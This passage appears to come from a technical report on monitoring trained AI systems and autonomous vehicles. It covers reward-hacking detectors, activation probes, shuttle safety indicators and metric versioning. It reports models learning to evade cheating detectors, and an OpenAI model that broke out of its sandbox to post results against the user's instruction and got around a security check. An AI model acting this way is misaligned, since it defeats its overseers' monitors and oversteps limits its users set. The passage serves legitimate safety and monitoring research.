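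4. A metric can reveal a decline only if its errors change little compared with the change in quality.
5. So a metric used in training is a poor monitor of the policy it helped to train.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) observed this effect in *HackTrace* when they trained Qwen3-8B, a language model, to pass programming tests and penalized it whenever a detector flagged its solution as cheating. One detector used only the words in the finished files. At first it separated cheating from honest solutions well, with an AUROC of 0.96. After 240 training steps its AUROC was 0.14, meaning it usually rated cheating solutions as less suspicious than honest ones. The model had largely stopped writing comments in its cheating solutions, and 46% of passing solutions were cheating again. Another detector, kept out of training, still flagged 96% of the cheating solutions.

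The pattern of a metric's errors may matter more than their number. In a similar coding task, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and erred at random. These suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors with the same or higher accuracy. A model can learn to exploit predictable mistakes but not random ones. For example, when the monitor was a language-model judge, the share of cheating answers that added an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%.

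Premise 3 describes a tendency and does not always hold. The detector that Jiang and colleagues recommend, which reads the model's internal activations, stayed accurate when they used it as a penalty. A simple detector based on 22 features of the code and tests also stayed accurate, with an AUROC of 0.98. These runs lasted at most 360 steps, and longer training might have exposed more weaknesses.

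Wong and colleagues had much less success with activation-based detectors. In most of their runs, the model first found ways of cheating that the detector missed, and then its activations shifted in a way that lowered the detector's score further. One likely reason for the difference is that they trained this detector on unrelated examples of deception, while Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on the coding task itself. When Wong and colleagues also trained a detector on the coding task, it suppressed cheating, but the activations still shifted in runs that presented the problems in a new order.

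### Holding metrics back

One objection is that good metrics are too scarce to leave out of training. A company that develops a reliable measure of sycophancy will want to use it to train less sycophantic models. Each metric it holds back may make the product worse, and human checks are expensive.

The objection is partly right, but monitoring needs much less data than training. A few hundred human-checked answers a week will not improve a large model by much, but they can reveal a decline of several percentage points. The operator can train on the plentiful metrics and hold back a few scarce ones for monitoring.

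Fresh data from the same measure guard against a policy that has adapted to particular training examples, but not against a bias in the measure itself. For example, new users' ratings from the same thumbs-up button did not expose GPT-4o's sycophancy.

Similar measures can also fail together. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges that played no part in the training dropped by 30% to 34%. The explanations that misled the first judge seem to have misled the others too. It is therefore safer to hold back a different kind of measure for monitoring. If a judge supplies the reward, the operator might monitor with human fact checks.

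A held-back metric also loses some of its independence each time the operator uses it to choose between versions. If ten versions are equally good and the metric's chance error has a standard deviation of one point, the version with the highest score will appear about 1.5 points better than it is, on average. Using the metric only to block clearly unacceptable versions, not to rank the rest, reduces this effect. The operator can also measure the chosen version again on new data, which removes the error due to chance but not any bias that the selection favoured.

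### Detecting reward hacking from activations

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can also miss reward hacking. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) found that such a monitor flagged only 18% of hacking outputs on average. Several other studies from 2026 instead used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it generates each word. Only someone who runs the model can access these.

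Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a detector in four steps:

1. Train one copy of a language model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking.
2. Record the activations of both copies and convert them into features, only a few of which are active at a time. The tool for this is a sparse autoencoder.
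3. Train a simple classifier to tell from these features which copy produced a given word.
4. Average the classifier's probabilities over the whole answer and the model's last four layers, and raise an alarm if the result is at least 0.5.

They tested the detector on new copies of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on data containing 5% to 90% hacking examples. They compared its alarms with GPT-4o's verdicts using the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most hacking answers and raises few false alarms. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. When the models reasoned before answering, the signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning but rose towards the end of Qwen's, so a monitor that checked only the start could miss hacking by Qwen.

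The main weakness of this design is that the classifier learned to tell the two copies of the model apart rather than to recognize hacking answers, so it could respond to any difference between the copies, including harmless differences in style. The experiment also used a single collection of hacking examples, and GPT-4o's verdicts may contain errors.

This weakness became clearer when Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, applied the detector to agents. The agents carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation that also let them cheat, for instance by choosing an easy grader or by claiming to have finished. These are the results for three copies of Qwen:

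| Hacking examples in training | Average detector score | Steps on which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| 100% | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The copy with the highest detector score rarely cheated. Wilhelm and Kao interpret the score as a sign of a general disposition that leads to cheating only in some circumstances.

They also tried to predict whether an agent's next action would be bad in any way, including by being invalid or counterproductive. Activations alone scored 0.549 on a measure of precision where random guessing scores 0.530. Adding entropy and information about the situation, such as the previous action, raised this to 0.693. Activations were more useful for predicting outright cheating, where information about the situation added almost nothing.

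An operator who updates a model may want to know whether its internal responses have changed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes probes that track, among other things, whether a model internally predicts that a solution will earn the proxy reward. Every version assesses the same fixed solutions, so a change in the probe's score comes from the model, not its inputs.

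Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem of recognizing a copy by labelling individual runs of a single model. They collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B tried to solve programming problems. A stronger language model judged most of the runs, and a simple rule labelled the rest. A run counted as cheating if the model attempted a shortcut, even if the shortcut failed. When the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successful shortcuts recognized attempts poorly, with AUROCs between 0.13 and 0.65. An operator who labels only incidents that caused harm might train a detector with the same weakness.

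The activation-based detector scores each word and averages the eight highest scores. Its AUROC was 0.987 on problems that did not appear in training. Combining it with other activation-based scores and the 22 features of the finished files raised the AUROC to 0.997. But those features alone reached 0.985, so activations added little once the files were complete. Activations are available earlier, however, and the AUROC was already 0.917 halfway through the model's final answer. The researchers did not test whether an alarm would come before the shortcut itself.

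The model in these runs had been told to pass the tests "by any means necessary". With a neutral prompt and tests it could not edit, it took shortcuts in only 37 of 4,000 runs (0.9%), compared with 22% before. At the threshold that had given 1% false alarms in the main test, the activation-based detector caught 27 of the 37 and flagged about 0.1% of honest runs, or roughly four false alarms. That is a good result, but the ratio of false alarms to detected shortcuts would be worse if shortcuts were rarer. If they occurred once in 10,000 runs, the same detector would raise about 14 false alarms for every shortcut it caught. Jiang and colleagues have not measured how often deployed agents take shortcuts.

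## Early warning of unsafe behaviour

Invented facts and flattery make a system worse at its job, but an operator also needs warning of behaviour that could injure someone. Performance measures are a poor guide to such behaviour, because a system can be safe or dangerous whether it does its task well or badly.

### Poor performance and unsafe behaviour

A shuttle that drives at walking pace and arrives ten minutes late performs poorly but endangers hardly anyone. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes the opposite case, a driving automation system that its developers programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. This saves time, and the software was working as designed, but it broke traffic law and led to a safety recall.

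Standards differ on what counts as a safety problem. ISO 26262, which covers road vehicles, defines harm as injury to people and addresses harm caused by malfunctions, so it does not easily cover a vehicle that deliberately rolls through stop signs. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, covers any substantial loss, including damage to property or the environment. Under UL 4600, a product is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable according to its safety case.

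The same behaviour can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. Driverless taxis in San Francisco sometimes stopped in the road in situations they could not handle. On an empty street this is only poor service, but a stopped car can block a fire engine. Koopman and Widen cite 74 reports from the city's fire department of driverless taxis interfering with its work. Nobody has definitively shown that any of these incidents injured a person, so a count of injuries would have missed the problem. Eleven of the 74 occurred around the Tenderloin, a small district with very frequent emergency calls. An operator could have logged how many minutes its cars spent blocking a lane in each district.

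### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator, such as injuries per million miles, records harm after it has happened. A leading indicator should change before severe harm occurs. Examples are near misses, hard braking and unexpected activations of a backup system. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone.

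Whether an indicator leads or lags depends on what the operator wants to predict. A near miss may be an early sign of injuries. But if an operator has claimed that its shuttle always keeps a safe distance, a near miss means the claim has already failed. Ratiu and colleagues therefore include near misses among the events that lagging indicators should capture.

To count near misses, the operator needs a definition. A common one uses time to collision, which is the time until two road users would touch if both kept their present speed and direction. For one vehicle directly behind another,

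time to collision = gap / (speed of the vehicle behind − speed of the vehicle ahead)

Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 8 metres per second, about 29 km/h, and a cyclist 15 metres ahead is travelling in the same direction at 3 metres per second. The gap closes at 5 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. The operator could log the lowest time to collision in each encounter and count anything below, say, 1.5 seconds as a near miss.

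Situations with the same time to collision can differ in danger. If the shuttle is 24 metres from a parked van, the time to collision is again 3 seconds, but the shuttle has to brake about 60% harder than behind the cyclist (1.33 metres per second squared instead of 0.83). If the shuttle follows two metres behind a bus at the same speed, the formula predicts no collision, although the shuttle would hit the bus if the bus stopped suddenly. The operator should therefore also log the following distance.

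### What a clean record can prove

Counting injuries directly would avoid these problems of definition, but injuries are too rare. If each trip has an independent probability p of causing an injury, the probability of n trips without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If the injury rate per trip is p, the probability of no injuries in n trips is 5% when pn is about 3. So after n trips without an injury, the 95% upper bound on the injury rate is roughly 3/n. A higher rate would have produced at least one injury with more than 95% probability.

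A shuttle that makes 50 trips a day completes 18,250 in a year. If none causes an injury, the upper bound on the injury rate is about one per 6,100 trips. To lower that bound to one per 100,000, the operator would need 300,000 trips without an injury, which would take one shuttle more than 16 years. A fleet of 100 shuttles could complete that many trips in 60 days.

The bound assumes a constant rate, so strictly speaking the count restarts with each software update that could affect safety. One injury raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

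Counting injuries is even less useful for noticing a change. Suppose a fault raises the true rate tenfold, from one injury per million trips to one per 100,000. The chance that a single shuttle completes a year without an injury falls only from 98% to 83%, so the operator will probably still see no injuries that year.

Near misses are frequent enough to reveal such a change much sooner. If they normally occur on one trip in 100, the shuttle has about 15 in thirty days. If the rate doubles, the shuttle has about 30, nearly four standard deviations above normal.

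### When near misses predict harm

The link between near misses and injuries can be written as

injuries per trip = near misses per trip × share of near misses that end in injury + injuries with no recorded near miss

Here a near miss is any encounter in which the time to collision falls below a chosen threshold, including the few that end in a crash. The number of near misses predicts the number of injuries if the share of near misses that end in injury stays about the same and few injuries occur without a recorded near miss.

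Both conditions can fail. If a shuttle starts carrying frail passengers, the same number of sudden stops may injure more of them. A new braking system might halve the number of near misses but make the remaining ones more severe. Counts of near misses and of broken rules also omit pedestrians whom the shuttle's sensors fail to detect.

One of the crashes that Koopman and Widen describe fits this last pattern. A driverless taxi was following an articulated bus. The taxi's software tracked the front half of the bus and ignored the back half, which the taxi then hit. Time to collision calculated from the front half would probably have looked safe until the impact.

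Koopman and Widen's cases also contain some evidence that less severe events share causes with more severe ones. An investigation of one driving automation system found a pattern of at least 14 crashes into emergency vehicles, with 15 injuries and one death. An operator that treated the early crashes as a warning might have prevented some of the later ones. But these were crashes, not near misses, and Koopman and Widen chose their cases to illustrate gaps in safety definitions, so the cases cannot show how often near misses predict harm.

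An operator's own records may not settle the question either. Suppose the shuttles complete 100,000 trips with 1,000 near misses and no injuries. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 injuries per 1,000 near misses. Multiplying by one near miss per 100 trips gives an upper bound of 3 injuries per 100,000 trips, the same bound the operator would get by ignoring the near misses. Near misses therefore don't strengthen the case that a service is safe unless the operator has other evidence of how often they end in injury, perhaps from a larger fleet. They are useful because they help the operator detect changes quickly.

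UL 4600 highly recommends that operators compare the predictions from leading indicators with the lagging indicators recorded later, and recalibrate the leading ones. Because injuries are few, this comparison will be slow. Light contacts are more frequent, so an operator could start by checking whether near misses predict them.

### Safety performance indicators under UL 4600

An indicator is more useful if the operator has decided in advance what a bad value would mean. UL 4600 requires this through safety performance indicators, each of which combines three things:

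- **Claim:** a statement in the safety case, such as "the shuttle leaves itself enough time to stop at occupied crossings".
- **Metric:** a measurement that bears on the claim, such as the share of approaches on which time to collision with a pedestrian falls below 1.5 seconds.
- **Threshold:** the value at which the operator accepts that the claim is false, such as one approach in 1,000.

A safety case is a tree of such claims. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe, more specific claims support it, and evidence supports the most specific ones. When a metric crosses its threshold, Ratiu and colleagues treat the attached claim as false and the safety case as defective. The top claim may still be true, because other safeguards may prevent a fault in one part from causing harm, but the operator has to find out how much the violation raises the overall risk.

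A safety claim can be false even when its metric stays within the threshold, because the metric may not capture every way the claim can fail. For example, a shuttle that always brakes in time for the pedestrians it detects may still fail to detect others.

When a metric is noisy, a violation does not always prove that a claim is false. With 200 approaches to occupied crossings a day, the threshold of one in 1,000 allows 6 near misses in thirty days. If the shuttle records 11, it has crossed the threshold, but a shuttle with a true rate of exactly one in 1,000 would record 11 or more about 4% of the time. The operator can either state the claim in terms of the recorded number or control false alarms statistically, as for any other threshold.

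### The argument pattern applied to the shuttle

Safety performance indicators rest on a separate argument, which Ratiu and colleagues say the standard often leaves implicit. They present this argument as a pattern in which the operator defines the indicators, collects and analyses violations, and responds to them.

The operator chose 1.5 seconds because a shuttle travelling at 8 metres per second is 12 metres from the pedestrian at that point. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of 2.7 metres per second squared, just short of a hard brake. The operator also needs a lagging indicator, such as contacts with pedestrians, and indicators for the more specific claims below this one, such as the claim that the shuttle detects pedestrians reliably.

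Engineers cannot directly measure a shuttle's chance of missing a pedestrian while it is in service, because the shuttle has no record of the pedestrians it misses. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* to show where engineers need proxies. They suggest estimating the detector's uncertainty, for instance from the disagreement among several models. Time of day, weather and vehicle speed also affect detection and are easy to record. The choice of proxies affects the vehicle's design, because the detection software has to pass their values to the monitor.

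The shuttle must reliably record and transmit each violation, and staff must find the cause before harm occurs. They have less time with a large fleet, because more vehicles are exposed to the same fault. Suppose 9 of the 11 near misses happened after dusk at one badly lit crossing, and the detector's uncertainty was high each time. That would suggest a detection problem rather than late braking.

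The operator responds by lowering the shuttle's speed at that crossing after dusk, asking the developers to retrain the detector on similar scenes, and correcting the claim in the safety case to exclude badly lit crossings until the retraining is done. In an extreme case, the operator would take the whole fleet out of service.

Ratiu and colleagues then look for ways the argument could fail. The indicators might miss too many violations, for example, or the response might come too late. For each weakness, they propose a second-level monitor, which they call a meta-SPI. These are some of the warning signs:

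| Warning sign | Likely weakness |
|---|---|
| A loss occurs, but no indicator on a more specific claim had crossed its threshold | The leading indicators do not give early warning |
| New violations arrive before staff have analysed the last ones | The operator is falling behind and needs to act at once |
| Staff cannot find a cause | The system records too little for diagnosis |
| Violations continue after a fix or a speed limit | The response does not work |

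If the shuttle hits a pedestrian without any earlier rise in near misses or detector uncertainty, the operator learns that its leading indicators were inadequate. But this check only works after a loss. Another monitor can find problems before a loss by comparing claims at different levels of the tree. If near misses at crossings exceed their threshold while detector uncertainty looks normal, the uncertainty measure is probably missing something.

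Researchers, some of them from the Volkswagen group, proposed the pattern. They call it an initial step and have not yet validated the second-level monitors. They also do not specify how many indicators are enough, and a large safety case has too many claims to give each its own indicator.

### How SMARLA predicts violations within an episode

The indicators so far accumulate over days or weeks. A monitor that could recognise danger during a trip would give the shuttle a chance to slow down before that trip ended badly. SMARLA, the classifier that Zolfagharian and colleagues built on a policy's value estimates, is an attempt at this. It works as follows:

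1. Run the trained policy many times from different starting points and label each run as safe or unsafe. For the simulated motorway, this gave 4,000 runs, of which 222 ended in a collision.
2. At each step, record the Q-value of every available action. Divide each by a constant d and round up. Situations with the same results for every action count as one abstract state.
3. Describe each run by a list of ones and zeros that records which abstract states it visited.
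4. Train a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees whose average prediction serves as the probability of a violation.
5. In service, update the list after every step and calculate the probability again.

For example, suppose d is 0.2 and there are two actions, with Q-values of 3.15 and 2.91. Dividing each by d and rounding up gives 16 and 15. A situation with values of 3.19 and 2.95 also gives 16 and 15, so SMARLA treats the two situations as the same. A first value of 3.21 would give 17 instead, which puts the situation in a different abstract state. On the motorway, this step reduced 115,730 situations to 136 abstract states, few enough for the forest to learn which ones tend to precede a collision.

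The alarm threshold is a 50% probability of a violation. Zolfagharian and colleagues compared three ways of applying it, using a confidence interval calculated from the disagreement among the trees. With 100 trees, an average probability of 45% and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the interval runs from about 39% to 51%. The upper bound exceeds 50%, so a cautious monitor would raise an alarm, while one that used the average would wait. These were the results in 1,000 test runs of each task:

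| Value compared with 50% | Car on a hill: average warning, false alarms | Pole balancing: average warning, false alarms | Motorway: average warning, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 74 steps, 2 | 105 steps, 11 | 3.1 steps, 46 |
| Average | 63 steps, 1 | 96 steps, 2 | 2.9 steps, 40 |
| Lower bound | 51 steps, 1 | 83 steps, 0 | 3.0 steps, 38 |

In the two simpler tasks, the upper bound gave more warning with only a few extra false alarms, which is why the researchers chose it. On the motorway it made little difference to the warning time. The monitor sometimes raised the alarm only one step before the collision, and it missed about a third of collisions. Whether three steps are enough depends on how long a step lasts and how quickly the vehicle can respond. A shuttle travelling at 8 metres per second that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs 2.7 seconds to stop.

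The researchers also tried recording how often a run visited each abstract state, instead of only whether it did. On the motorway, the average warning time rose to about 4 steps, but false alarms rose from 46 to 67.

As with the detector of coding shortcuts, a larger share of alarms would be false in service, where violations are rarer. If one motorway run in 1,000 ended in a collision, instead of 59, the same detection and false-alarm rates would produce about 72 false alarms for every collision predicted. Any automatic response would then have to be mild, such as a slight reduction in speed.

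The confidence interval narrows as the forest gains trees, even if the number of training runs stays the same, so it does not reflect all the uncertainty in the monitor's predictions. The researchers also compared thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% on the same test runs they used to report accuracy, so the results may be slightly optimistic. They recommend that operators repeat the comparison for their own system.

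The part of SMARLA most relevant to drift is how it handles unfamiliar situations. If a run reaches an abstract state that never appeared in training, the monitor can either stop the run or ignore the state. The researchers ignored these states because they were rare in the tests. These states might become common on a new route, and logging how often they occur would give an operator a simple measure of how far SMARLA's predictions apply.

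### How Progress Probes read a robot's activations

SMARLA needs examples of unsafe runs, which are costly to collect with real machines. In *Progress Probes $P^2$*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) present a monitor that learns only from successful runs. They used π0.5, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements.

The method relies on the assumption that the policy's activations encode how much of the task remains. In a successful demonstration of length T, the share remaining at step t is 1 − t/T, so nobody has to label the data by hand. The researchers fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict this number. During a run, they compare the prediction with what they would expect at that point in a successful run of average length:

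score = predicted share remaining − (1 − t / average length)

Suppose successful runs take 200 steps on average. At step 100, half of the task should remain. If the probe estimates that 80% remains, the score is 0.3, meaning the robot is well behind schedule. The monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, and never when the robot is ahead of schedule. The researchers set the threshold using successful demonstrations held back from training.

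The probe was trained on 300 simulated demonstrations of six tasks and tested on 600 runs by the policy, half of which failed. Its AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones was 0.909. When it was trained on three of the tasks and tested on the other three, its AUROC was 0.900.

The table shows how early it caught failures when 5% of successful runs caused a false alarm, compared with two versions of SAFE (the activation-based detector discussed earlier) and with Robometer, a model with 4 billion parameters that judges progress from video:

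| Monitor | Failures caught by halfway | Failures caught by the end | Trained on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 19% | 64% | No |
| SAFE, without memory | 8% | 77% | Yes |
| SAFE, with memory | 37% | 72% | Yes |
| Robometer, after further training | 34% | 72% | Yes |

None of the monitors would have prevented most failures in the first half of a run. Progress Probes caught fewer failures overall but needed no examples of failure. The probe took 0.026 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 550 for Robometer. When the probe caught a failure, its alarm came on average 60% of the way through the run. Bhardwaj and colleagues marked by hand when each failure began, but they report alarm times only as a share of the run, so it is unclear how often the alarm came before the failure began.

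Elapsed time may account for part of the accuracy, since failed runs probably last longer than successful ones, as they did in the tests of SAFE. At step 300 in the example above, the expected share remaining is −0.5, so the score would be 0.5 even if the probe estimated that the task was complete. Comparing the score's accuracy with that of elapsed time alone would show how much the activations add.

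The false-alarm rate in service could also differ from 5%, because the threshold comes from demonstrations and a policy's own successful runs may be slower. Even at 5%, a robot that fails on 1% of runs would trigger about 6 correct alarms and 50 false ones in 1,000 runs.

In 20 runs of each of six tasks on a real robot arm, the method recognised moments after a failure had begun with an AUROC of 0.78. The researchers found it weaker when the task was pouring coffee beans, where spills can happen by chance and are hard to see in the images.

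This monitor tracks performance, and its alarm means that the robot is behind schedule. The alarm could go off when a robot waits for a person to move their hand out of the way, and might not go off when a robot knocks over a glass but finishes on time. An operator concerned with injuries would need to add a measure of danger, such as the robot's speed near people.

### OpenAI's long-running model

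For language-model agents, the dangerous event may be an unauthorised action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff monitored access to the model, and it behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not revealed.

In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. The user had told it to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and deliberately got around a security check that had blocked it.

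OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new evaluations, and trained the model to retain its instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would never approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

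Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It published no detection or false-alarm rates, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same actions in the replay. One of the missed actions was a command that could have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. The command failed only because it timed out, so as a leading indicator it counts as a near miss despite its minor outcome.

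When the post was published, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access returned. The 3/n rule applies to that record too, but OpenAI does not give n, the number of sessions.

Several proxy metrics might have given earlier warning. OpenAI does not say whether it was tracking any of them:

| Proxy metric | Sign of trouble | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Further attempts after a block | The agent keeps trying where earlier models returned to the user | A temporary fault that a retry fixes |
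| Actions outside the user's stated limits | The agent prepares to post somewhere the user did not approve | Conflicting instructions |
| Stated intentions | Its notes mention getting past a control | The task itself concerns security |
| Recall of instructions | It restates the user's limits less accurately as the session goes on | The user has changed the limits |

The most promising proxy metric is probably the number of further attempts a model makes after it meets a restriction. OpenAI reports that earlier models usually stopped at that point, while the new model often kept trying. Suppose earlier models returned to the user in 95% of blocked sessions and the new one did so in 60%. Forty blocked sessions from each would show the difference at about four standard errors, even if every attempt had failed. The sessions would have to be long enough, though, since a ten-minute test would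 have missed most of the hour the new model spent looking for a way to post.

In the case of the private solutions, the model also wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was trying to get around the check. Operators cannot count on every model to disclose its intentions this way, since monitors of written reasoning have missed most reward hacking in some tests.

These metrics are easy to pick out in hindsight. The model's persistence also made it useful, and a single model's behaviour cannot show that repeated attempts predict unauthorised actions in general. An operator would have to compare repeated attempts with unauthorised actions across many models and tasks, as UL 4600 recommends for leading indicators.

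OpenAI has since moved closer to the practice of other safety-critical industries. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases for its largest training runs as an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), also from OpenAI, outlines a monitoring system for internal use that starts with activation probes, passes through several layers of automated review and ends with a human response. In a safety case for an agent, one claim might be that the agent returns to the user when a control blocks it. The metric would be the share of blocked sessions in which it does so, and the developer would have to choose the threshold before the first violation.

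## Keeping versions of reward and scenario definitions

Choosing a threshold in advance achieves little if someone later changes the formula behind the metric. Suppose the shuttle's developers lower the penalty for a hard brake from 2 points to 1, and the shuttle then starts to brake hard twice a trip instead of once:

- before: 10 − 2 × 1 = 8
- after: 10 − 1 × 2 = 8

Anyone who sees only the averages will think nothing has happened. If the developers kept no record of the new penalty, nobody can later work out from the averages what changed, because the difference between two averages combines a change in how the shuttle drives with a change in how the software scores it. Averages from before and after the penalty was added therefore can't be compared, and any safety claim that relies on comparing them is unsupported.

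Changes to reward and scenario definitions are easy to miss because they often look like routine maintenance. Correcting a unit conversion in the code that counts hard brakes can change the average count as much as a real fault would.

### What needs a version

A version is a fixed copy of something, with a label that refers only to that copy. Everything that can move a score or an alarm needs one:

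| Item | Example of a change | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code and weights | The hard-brake penalty rises from 2 to 3 | The code and every weight |
| Reward-model checkpoint | Developers retrain the model on newer human choices | The model's saved parameters |
| Judge prompt | The instructions now penalise long answers | The full instructions, the judge model's version and its settings |
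| Metric code | A new filter smooths out brief peaks in deceleration | The code and its settings |
| Scenario definition | "Near a pedestrian" now means within 10 metres, not 5 | The conditions and the range of each parameter |
| Reference data | Staff remove a week with a faulty sensor | The list of trips included |
| Threshold | The tolerance rises from 1 point to 1.5 | The value, the date and the reason |

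The log entry for each score should list the policy that produced the behaviour and everything used to compute the score: the reward or metric code with its weights, any reward model or judge with its prompt, and the scenario definition if the score covers only certain situations. Reference data and thresholds do not affect the score, so they belong in the record of each alarm check, including checks that raised no alarm.

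These details can be stored separately from the scores. The shuttle's log could record "policy 12, reward 4" next to each trip's score, and a separate file could define reward 4. A label such as "latest" is useless because its meaning changes. A safer label is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file's contents, since any edit to the file produces a different hash.

### Splitting a change in the shuttle's score

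Suppose the developers raise the hard-brake penalty from 2 to 3 and release a new policy on the same day. Over the next month, the average trip earns 9.9 progress points with 0.8 hard brakes and no contacts. The reported score falls from 8.0 to 7.5, which makes the new policy look worse.

Because the operator kept the old logs, it can rescore them, which means running the new reward code on the old trips. It can also run the old code on the new trips:

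| | Old definition (penalty of 2) | New definition (penalty of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy's trips | 10 − 2 × 1 = 8.0 | 10 − 3 × 1 = 7.0 |
| New policy's trips | 9.9 − 2 × 0.8 = 8.3 | 9.9 − 3 × 0.8 = 7.5 |

The old trips are worth 7.0 under the new definition, so the fall of half a point has two parts:

- change in operation: 7.5 − 7.0 = +0.5
- change in definition: 7.0 − 8.0 = −1.0

The service has improved, and the heavier penalty hides the improvement.

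The size of each part depends on which definition the operator uses to compare the trips. Under the old definition, operation improved by only 0.3 points and the change in definition accounts for −0.8. The split differs because the shuttle avoids 0.2 hard brakes a trip, which is worth 0.6 points at the new penalty and 0.4 at the old one. The new definition is usually the sensible choice because it reflects what the operator wants now.

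Sometimes the service improves under one definition and gets worse under the other. If the new policy had earned 10.5 progress points with 1.2 hard brakes, its score would have risen by 0.1 points under the old definition and fallen by 0.1 under the new one. Rescoring cannot settle that case, so the operator has to decide whether the extra progress is worth the rougher ride.

When the reward definition changes, the alarm threshold has to change too. Suppose the alarm went off below 7, one point under the reference average. Under the new definition, a shuttle that drove exactly as it did in the reference period would average 7.0 and set off the alarm about half the time. Lowering the threshold to 6 restores the one-point margin, but a point now corresponds to a third of a hard brake instead of half. An operator who still wants to tolerate half an extra hard brake per trip needs a threshold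 of 5.5. The operator should also recalculate the standard deviation from the rescored trips, because a heavier penalty usually makes scores vary more.

The half-point improvement in operation still mixes the effect of the new policy with everything else that changed that month, such as lighter traffic. To separate them, the operator can run both policies during the same weeks and choose at random which one drives each trip. Suppose the old policy now averages 7.2 under the new definition, while the new policy averages 7.5:

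- effect of the policy: 7.5 − 7.2 = +0.3
- effect of the environment: 7.2 − 7.0 = +0.2

If single trips have a standard deviation of 1.4, a difference of 0.3 reaches two standard errors after about 175 trips with each policy, which takes a week at 50 trips a day. If the old policy has a known safety fault, the operator can't use it for these trips. The operator could instead run it in the background without letting it control the shuttle, but this only shows what the policy would have done next, not how the trip would have turned out.

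### When old logs cannot be rescored

Rescoring requires logs that contain everything the new definition uses. If only a weight changes, the stored counts are enough. If the developers lower the deceleration that counts as a hard brake from 4 to 3 metres per second squared, the operator needs the deceleration recorded throughout each trip, because the old counts exclude stops between 3 and 4. A new penalty for sharp cornering can be applied only to trips with a record of sideways acceleration.

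Scores that depend on people's choices are harder still. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) recounts the history of MovieLens, a film recommendation site that University of Minnesota researchers have run since 1997. In February 2003, the site began accepting ratings in half stars instead of whole ones. A user who gave a film four stars before that date might have given it three and a half or four and a half afterwards, and no calculation can determine which.

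Old logs also become unusable when a provider withdraws the model used as a judge or when privacy rules require the operator to delete conversations. After losing a judge, the operator can still use a new judge to score any old answers it kept, but it can no longer use the withdrawn model on new answers.

The best protection is to run both definitions for a while before switching. Suppose an old and a new judge score the same 400 answers, and the new judge's scores are 0.30 lower on average. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% margin of error for the average difference is ±0.05. The operator can then add 0.30 to the new scores when comparing them with the old series. The correction may fail if customers start asking different kinds of questions, because the two judges may disagree more about some kinds than others.

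If there was no such overlap and rescoring is impossible, the operator should start a new series and mark the break on every chart. The new series needs its own reference period, so the monitor will have little to compare against for the first few weeks.

### Scenario definitions

A scenario definition is a precise description of a class of situations used to test a system or score its logs. It specifies the road users and events involved and a range for each parameter, such as distance or speed. It should also state which part of the operational design domain it covers. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road types, weather and times of day, in which the developers intend the system to work.

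Foretellix's *Introducing the Evaluation Pipeline*, the documentation for a commercial tool that tests automated vehicles, includes an example scenario for finding moments when a person is close to the moving vehicle. In the sample settings, the person must be within 5 metres, the vehicle must be travelling at 5 miles per hour or more, and the encounter can last up to 10 seconds. The software searches recorded drives and simulations for every interval that meets these conditions.

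Changing any of these ranges can alter a pass rate without any change in the driving. Suppose the shuttle's operator uses this scenario and counts an encounter as passed if the shuttle stays at least one metre from the person. These are the results from the same month under three definitions:

| Definition | Encounters | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 metres, dry weather | 400 | 380 | 95% |
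| Within 10 metres, dry weather | 1,000 | 980 | 98% |
| Within 5 metres, dry weather or rain | 500 | 460 | 92% |

Widening the distance to 10 metres adds 600 encounters that all pass automatically because the person never came within 5 metres. Including rain adds 100 difficult encounters, 20 of which fail. Only the overall rate changes, as it does when the traffic mix changes.

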